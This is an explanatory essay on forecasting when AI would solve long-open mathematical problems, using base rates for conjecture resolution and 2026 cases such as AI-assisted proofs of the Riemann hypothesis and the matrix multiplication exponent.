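Muehlhauser places the peak of excessive optimism about AI between 1956 and 1973. The statistician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in scientific progress by 1978. By 1970 he expected a comparable machine around 1994, 16 years later than his first date. Researchers then became more cautious, partly because they remembered the failed predictions.

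Famous quotations exaggerate early optimism about AI. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27 percent expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42 percent thought they would take more than 50.

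In chess, the direction of insiders' forecasting errors changed quickly. When Levy won his bet in 1978, the obvious lesson was that insiders expected too much. But the dates Thompson forecast three years later and Hyatt forecast in 1993 turned out to be too late, and applying that lesson would have made them even later.

AI researchers in general have tended to be too pessimistic in their recent forecasts, most clearly since 2022. One likely reason is that progress sped up while many people, including Todd, kept forecasting at the old pace. The heads of the companies building the most advanced systems have not shared this bias. They know what their teams are about to try, and they have an interest in sounding confident to investors. Experts outside those companies know less about unreleased work, which may partly explain why they were surprised more often.

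Bringing every expert's date forward by a fixed amount would therefore be risky. It would improve the forecasts in a typical academic survey from 2022 but make a company leader's forecast worse, and it would fail for everyone if progress slowed.

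## Does long failure on open mathematical problems say when AI will solve them?

Unlike the failures in games, nearly all the failures on open mathematical problems are by people attempting the task itself. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, and mathematicians failed to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Google DeepMind began trying to solve mathematical problems with AI only in 2018, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of Riemann's hypothesis that he had found with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic.

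Human failure on a problem shows how hard it is for people using the techniques they know. It is also some evidence of how hard the problem is for AI models, because they learn from the same literature. But forecasters cannot infer from it when a sufficiently good machine will arrive.

### How long conjectures stay open

Forecasters could take a base rate from AI Impacts. Its researchers listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, recorded when mathematicians proposed and resolved each one, and used the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate the share still open after any number of years (Bergal, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*).

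This method also uses the unsolved cases. Suppose a list has ten conjectures, and one is solved after 20 years, leaving 9/10 open. Two others are still open but only 30 years old, so the method counts them only up to that age. If one of the remaining seven is solved after 40 years, the estimated share still open at that age is 9/10 × 6/7, or 77 percent.

The results closely fitted an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. The annual chance of a resolution, meaning a proof or a disproof, is therefore 1 − 0.5^(1/117), or 0.59 percent. On an exponential curve this chance stays constant, so a conjecture that has been open for a century is as likely to be resolved next year as a new one. The table compares this with two rules from earlier, with Davidson's formula starting at the same chance, about 1/170.

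| For a problem open for 100 years | Next year | Next 10 years | Next 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve | 0.6% | 6% | 26% |
| Laplace's rule | 1.0% | 9% | 33% |
| Davidson's formula, one virtual success | 0.4% | 4% | 16% |

If conjectures differed greatly in difficulty, the easy ones would be solved first and the annual chance of solving the rest would decline. The curve shows no such decline, but its later part is based on few conjectures, and Bergal lists biases in both directions. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which makes waits look shorter, or if it was unusually hard, which makes them look longer.

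Davidson used 1/170 as one of four guides to the chance of AGI in the first year of research. He thought this reference class had better data than any of his others, but called it the least informative because he doubted that resolving a conjecture was much like developing AGI. On its own, it would have given about a 6 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

The historical solution rate was also a poor guide to when AI would solve conjectures, since it was based almost entirely on problems solved by people. In the earlier model of two routes to a goal, it describes only the old route. If a forecaster in 2025 had given AI a separate 5 percent chance per year of settling one century-old problem, the ten-year forecast would have risen from 6 percent to 44 percent. Even a 1 percent annual chance would have raised it to 15 percent.

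### The problems that fell in 2026

The table lists some of the best-known results. Starting dates are debatable, because mathematicians often worked on a question before anyone stated it in its final form.

| Problem | Open since | Years | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 167 | True |
| Erdős's problem on distinct sums | 1931 | 95 | False |
| Whether smooth fluid flows stay smooth (Navier–Stokes) | 1934 | 92 | They can break down |
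| Exponent of matrix multiplication | 1969 | 57 | 9/4, not 2 |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | 1982 | 44 | False |
| Minimum spanning trees in linear time without randomness | 1995 | 31 | Possible |

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the primes are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros all lie in a vertical strip, with real part between 0 and 1. Riemann conjectured that every zero in the strip has real part 1/2. Until 2026, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region at the edge of the strip, which narrowed toward nothing farther from the real axis. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that no zero has real part above 7/8. Because the zeros in the strip are symmetric about its center line, this also ruled out any in the strip with real part below 1/8.

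*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that "no one ever imagined" proving such a result without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis. The result gave forecasters a partial success they could measure, which 167 years of failure had not. Alpöge's timeline, described in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), starts with an OpenAI announcement that day and ends 41 days later with the full proof.

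Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports compiling all 175,187 files and running a second, independently written checker, which also accepted the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

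Most of the people who failed earlier could not have tried this approach. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta the argument drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Someone working on the problem in 1920 lacked those tools. Claude also had human help. Alpöge wrote that he had found two ideas to combine and guided Claude to the right setting, and that Claude then far outpaced him.

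People can come close to solving a problem and still fail for decades to finish it, as they did with minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan published a method for finding one whose expected running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, but it relied on random choices. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed the need for random choices. They credited the main ideas entirely to an AI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

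In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that they could prove was as fast as possible, although they could not determine how fast that was. If the new algorithm works only by comparing edge weights, as the classic version of the problem requires, then theirs has always run in linear time. In that case, people had a linear-time algorithm they could run on a computer for 24 years before they could prove it was linear.

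### When the goal was impossible

The method students learn for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or square tables of numbers, takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to 2.81, and by 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had reached 2.376. Over the next 34 years, researchers lowered it only to 2.371. Many still expected the best possible exponent to be 2, which is the minimum because a program must read all n² entries. In November 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

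Mathematicians can sometimes prove a method's limits, whereas chess and Go programmers could only guess at them. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that a wide class of variants of the leading approach could never bring the exponent of matrix multiplication below about 2.308. That bound applied only to the method, and OpenAI's algorithm got below it. The lowest possible exponent is 9/4. Anyone who concluded from the long failure that 2 was out of reach was right, but anyone who concluded that 2.37 was nearly the best possible was wrong.

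Researchers' failure to reach 2 was real but weak evidence that 2 was impossible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster in 1969 was 70 percent sure that the exponent was 2 and thought that, if so, researchers had a 10 percent chance of proving it in each decade. Six decades of failure would have lowered the forecaster's confidence only to 55 percent, because researchers would probably have failed to prove it in that time even if it were true.

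The long failure to settle the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is harder to interpret, because mathematicians had failed both to prove it and to disprove it. The conjecture is, roughly, that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. After Michael Freedman settled the continuous version in 1982, some topologists tried to prove the smooth version while others looked for a counterexample. An OpenAI model constructed a counterexample in December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

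The attempts to prove the conjecture were bound to fail, but a search for a counterexample could have succeeded. Suppose a conjecture is equally likely to be true or false. If mathematicians have a 2 percent chance per year of proving it when it is true, and the same chance of disproving it when it is false, then 40 years without an answer leave the odds even. If they mostly look for proofs, and the chances are instead 3 percent and 1 percent, the same 40 years raise the probability that it is false to 69 percent. A forecaster therefore needs to know what people were trying to do as well as how long they tried.

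Paul Erdős's conjecture about distinct sums, which dates from 1931, looked nearly proved but was false. The problem is to choose n whole numbers between 1 and N so that no two subsets have the same sum. Powers of two work, with N equal to 2^(n−1), and Erdős conjectured that N could never be smaller than some fixed fraction of 2^n. He and Leo Moser proved a bound that fell short by a factor of about √n, and mathematicians spent decades trying to close the gap. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by constructing sets for which N is as small a fraction of 2^n as one likes, which means the gap could never have been closed completely.

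How long a failure has lasted does not show which kind it is. The Riemann hypothesis had resisted proof for longer than any other problem in the table, and it was true. But mathematicians had evidence besides the failed proofs, since computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception.

"Impossible" also has a narrower meaning here than in forecasts of AGI. Nobody will ever reach exponent 2, but researchers did find the correct exponent. A forecast of when somebody will settle a question can come true whether the answer is yes or no, but a forecast of when somebody will prove a particular answer can't come true if that answer is wrong. The exception is a statement that can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms, and some of the remaining open problems may be of this type.

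### True statements and missing methods

When the goal was possible, failure mostly reflected the methods and effort available. A 1970 theorem says that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The corresponding question for fractions stayed open for another 56 years. Leech and colleagues explain that nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. OpenAI proved that no such algorithm exists for fractions either, using a route that doesn't need that definition.

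Some long-open problems had received little effort. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, notes that many of those solved by AI were obscure and had been forgotten until the site made them popular. Their solutions were straightforward variations on familiar techniques. A forecaster who counts every year since Erdős posed such a problem as a failed attempt makes the same mistake as one who, in forecasting progress in checkers, counted the years when nobody was writing a serious program.

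A shortage of effort cannot explain all the problems AI solved. Bloom singles out three of them, including the unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI disproved in May 2026, as famous questions with many papers and partial results about them.

### How many problems did AI fail to solve?

A list of solved problems, like a list of games that machines have mastered, leaves out the failures. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in 2026 that "Successes are announced and failures are not." The table gives the cases with at least approximate counts of both successes and failures.

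| Problems | Given to AI | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements from Erdős problems, earlier proof-search system | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Selected Erdős conjectures, GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| The same conjectures, with extra attempts | 68 | 5 | 7% |
| OpenAI's October 2026 release | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |
| Problems people had already solved, GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 70% |

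Adamczewski and Bloom ran the most careful of these tests. Bloom chose conjectures that were open in August 2026 and would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other leading models solved none.

Further attempts with Astra brought the total to five resolved conjectures, three proved and two disproved, at a cost of more than $220,000. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. That is about three attempts per conjecture, too few to show that the model can't solve a conjecture. Astra solved two of its five in only one of three attempts each. If its chance of solving another conjecture were also one in three per attempt, it would fail three times in a row about 30 percent of the time.

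OpenAI's release was much larger. The company gave its model roughly 4,000 problems, and Leech and colleagues count 372 with results. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took an average of about three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service. At the historical rate for notable conjectures, people would have resolved about 24 of 4,000 in a year. The model fully solved about ten times as many, though many of OpenAI's problems were less notable than those conjectures.

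OpenAI had disclosed less about ten results it announced in August. According to an unconfirmed rumour passed on by theHigherGeometer (2026), it had tried about 500 problems, which would be a 2 percent success rate.

The last row of the table is the best evidence that human failure on a problem tells us something about how machines will do on it. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, used ten problems that mathematicians had recently solved, each with a proof of at most 12 pages. Astra solved seven, and a more elaborate system built on it solved nine. Astra had solved only 3 percent of Bloom's open conjectures, with one attempt at each. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because First Proof accepted ordinary written proofs and Bloom picked unusually hard problems. Even so, the current model is much more likely to fail on a problem that people have failed to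 solve than on one they have solved.

That helps forecast how this month's model will do on a particular problem. It is much less useful for forecasting ten years ahead, or even one, because the models change. Of the five models on Bloom's list, only the newest scored above zero.

### What mathematicians expected

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, made one of the earliest serious forecasts in an essay published in 2000. He expected a short golden age in which computers would take over the duller parts of research. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes his prediction that "during the next century" computers would become good enough at proving theorems to revolutionize pure mathematics. He was right, but his forecast covered a hundred years, so it was hard to get wrong. In 2026 he said that a model had twice solved, on its first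 attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on.

In 2025 Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto made a bet that gave AI only a 25 percent chance of writing a paper at the level of the best human mathematicians by 2030. A year later he expected to lose. By then, AI models had solved over half of the research problems in First Proof's opening set, and Litt wrote that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer", as Quanta Magazine reported.

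For the Riemann hypothesis, the clearest forecast came from Metaculus, whose users are mostly not mathematicians. Mowshowitz reports that they were predicting a proof in the 2040s as recently as July 2026, and in about 2035 just before the announcement. If we read the July forecast as an even chance of a proof by 2045, with the same chance each year, it implies 3.6 percent a year. That is six times the historical rate, so these forecasters had allowed for AI, but it implies only about a 1 percent chance of a proof before December. Some users rarely update their answers, so an up-to-date forecast would have predicted a somewhat earlier date.

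Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as the one to watch. A mistaken 1 percent forecast about it is therefore harder to dismiss than one about a result that became famous only after AI produced it. The mistake would mean little if we had found it by searching hundreds of forecasts for the worst.

Claude gave a worse answer, putting the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05 percent and calling anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. The fitted curve gives 0.065 percent for 40 days, so Claude's estimate was about what a forecaster would get from the historical record alone, with no allowance for the AI systems then working on the problem.

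After the Riemann proof, some forecasters became much more optimistic. The P versus NP problem, open since 1971, asks whether every puzzle whose solution a computer can check quickly is also one it can solve quickly. Within about a week, prediction markets raised the chance of an answer before 2028 from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. By Bayes' rule, that move is justified only if the Riemann proof was at least 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP is settled before 2028 as in one where it isn't. Mowshowitz thought 5 percent had been too low but called the jump an overreaction. One reason to agree with him is that researchers have proved that several standard techniques cannot settle P versus NP. AI will need a method that avoids those limits, and success with the Riemann hypothesis is only indirect evidence that it will find one within a year or so.
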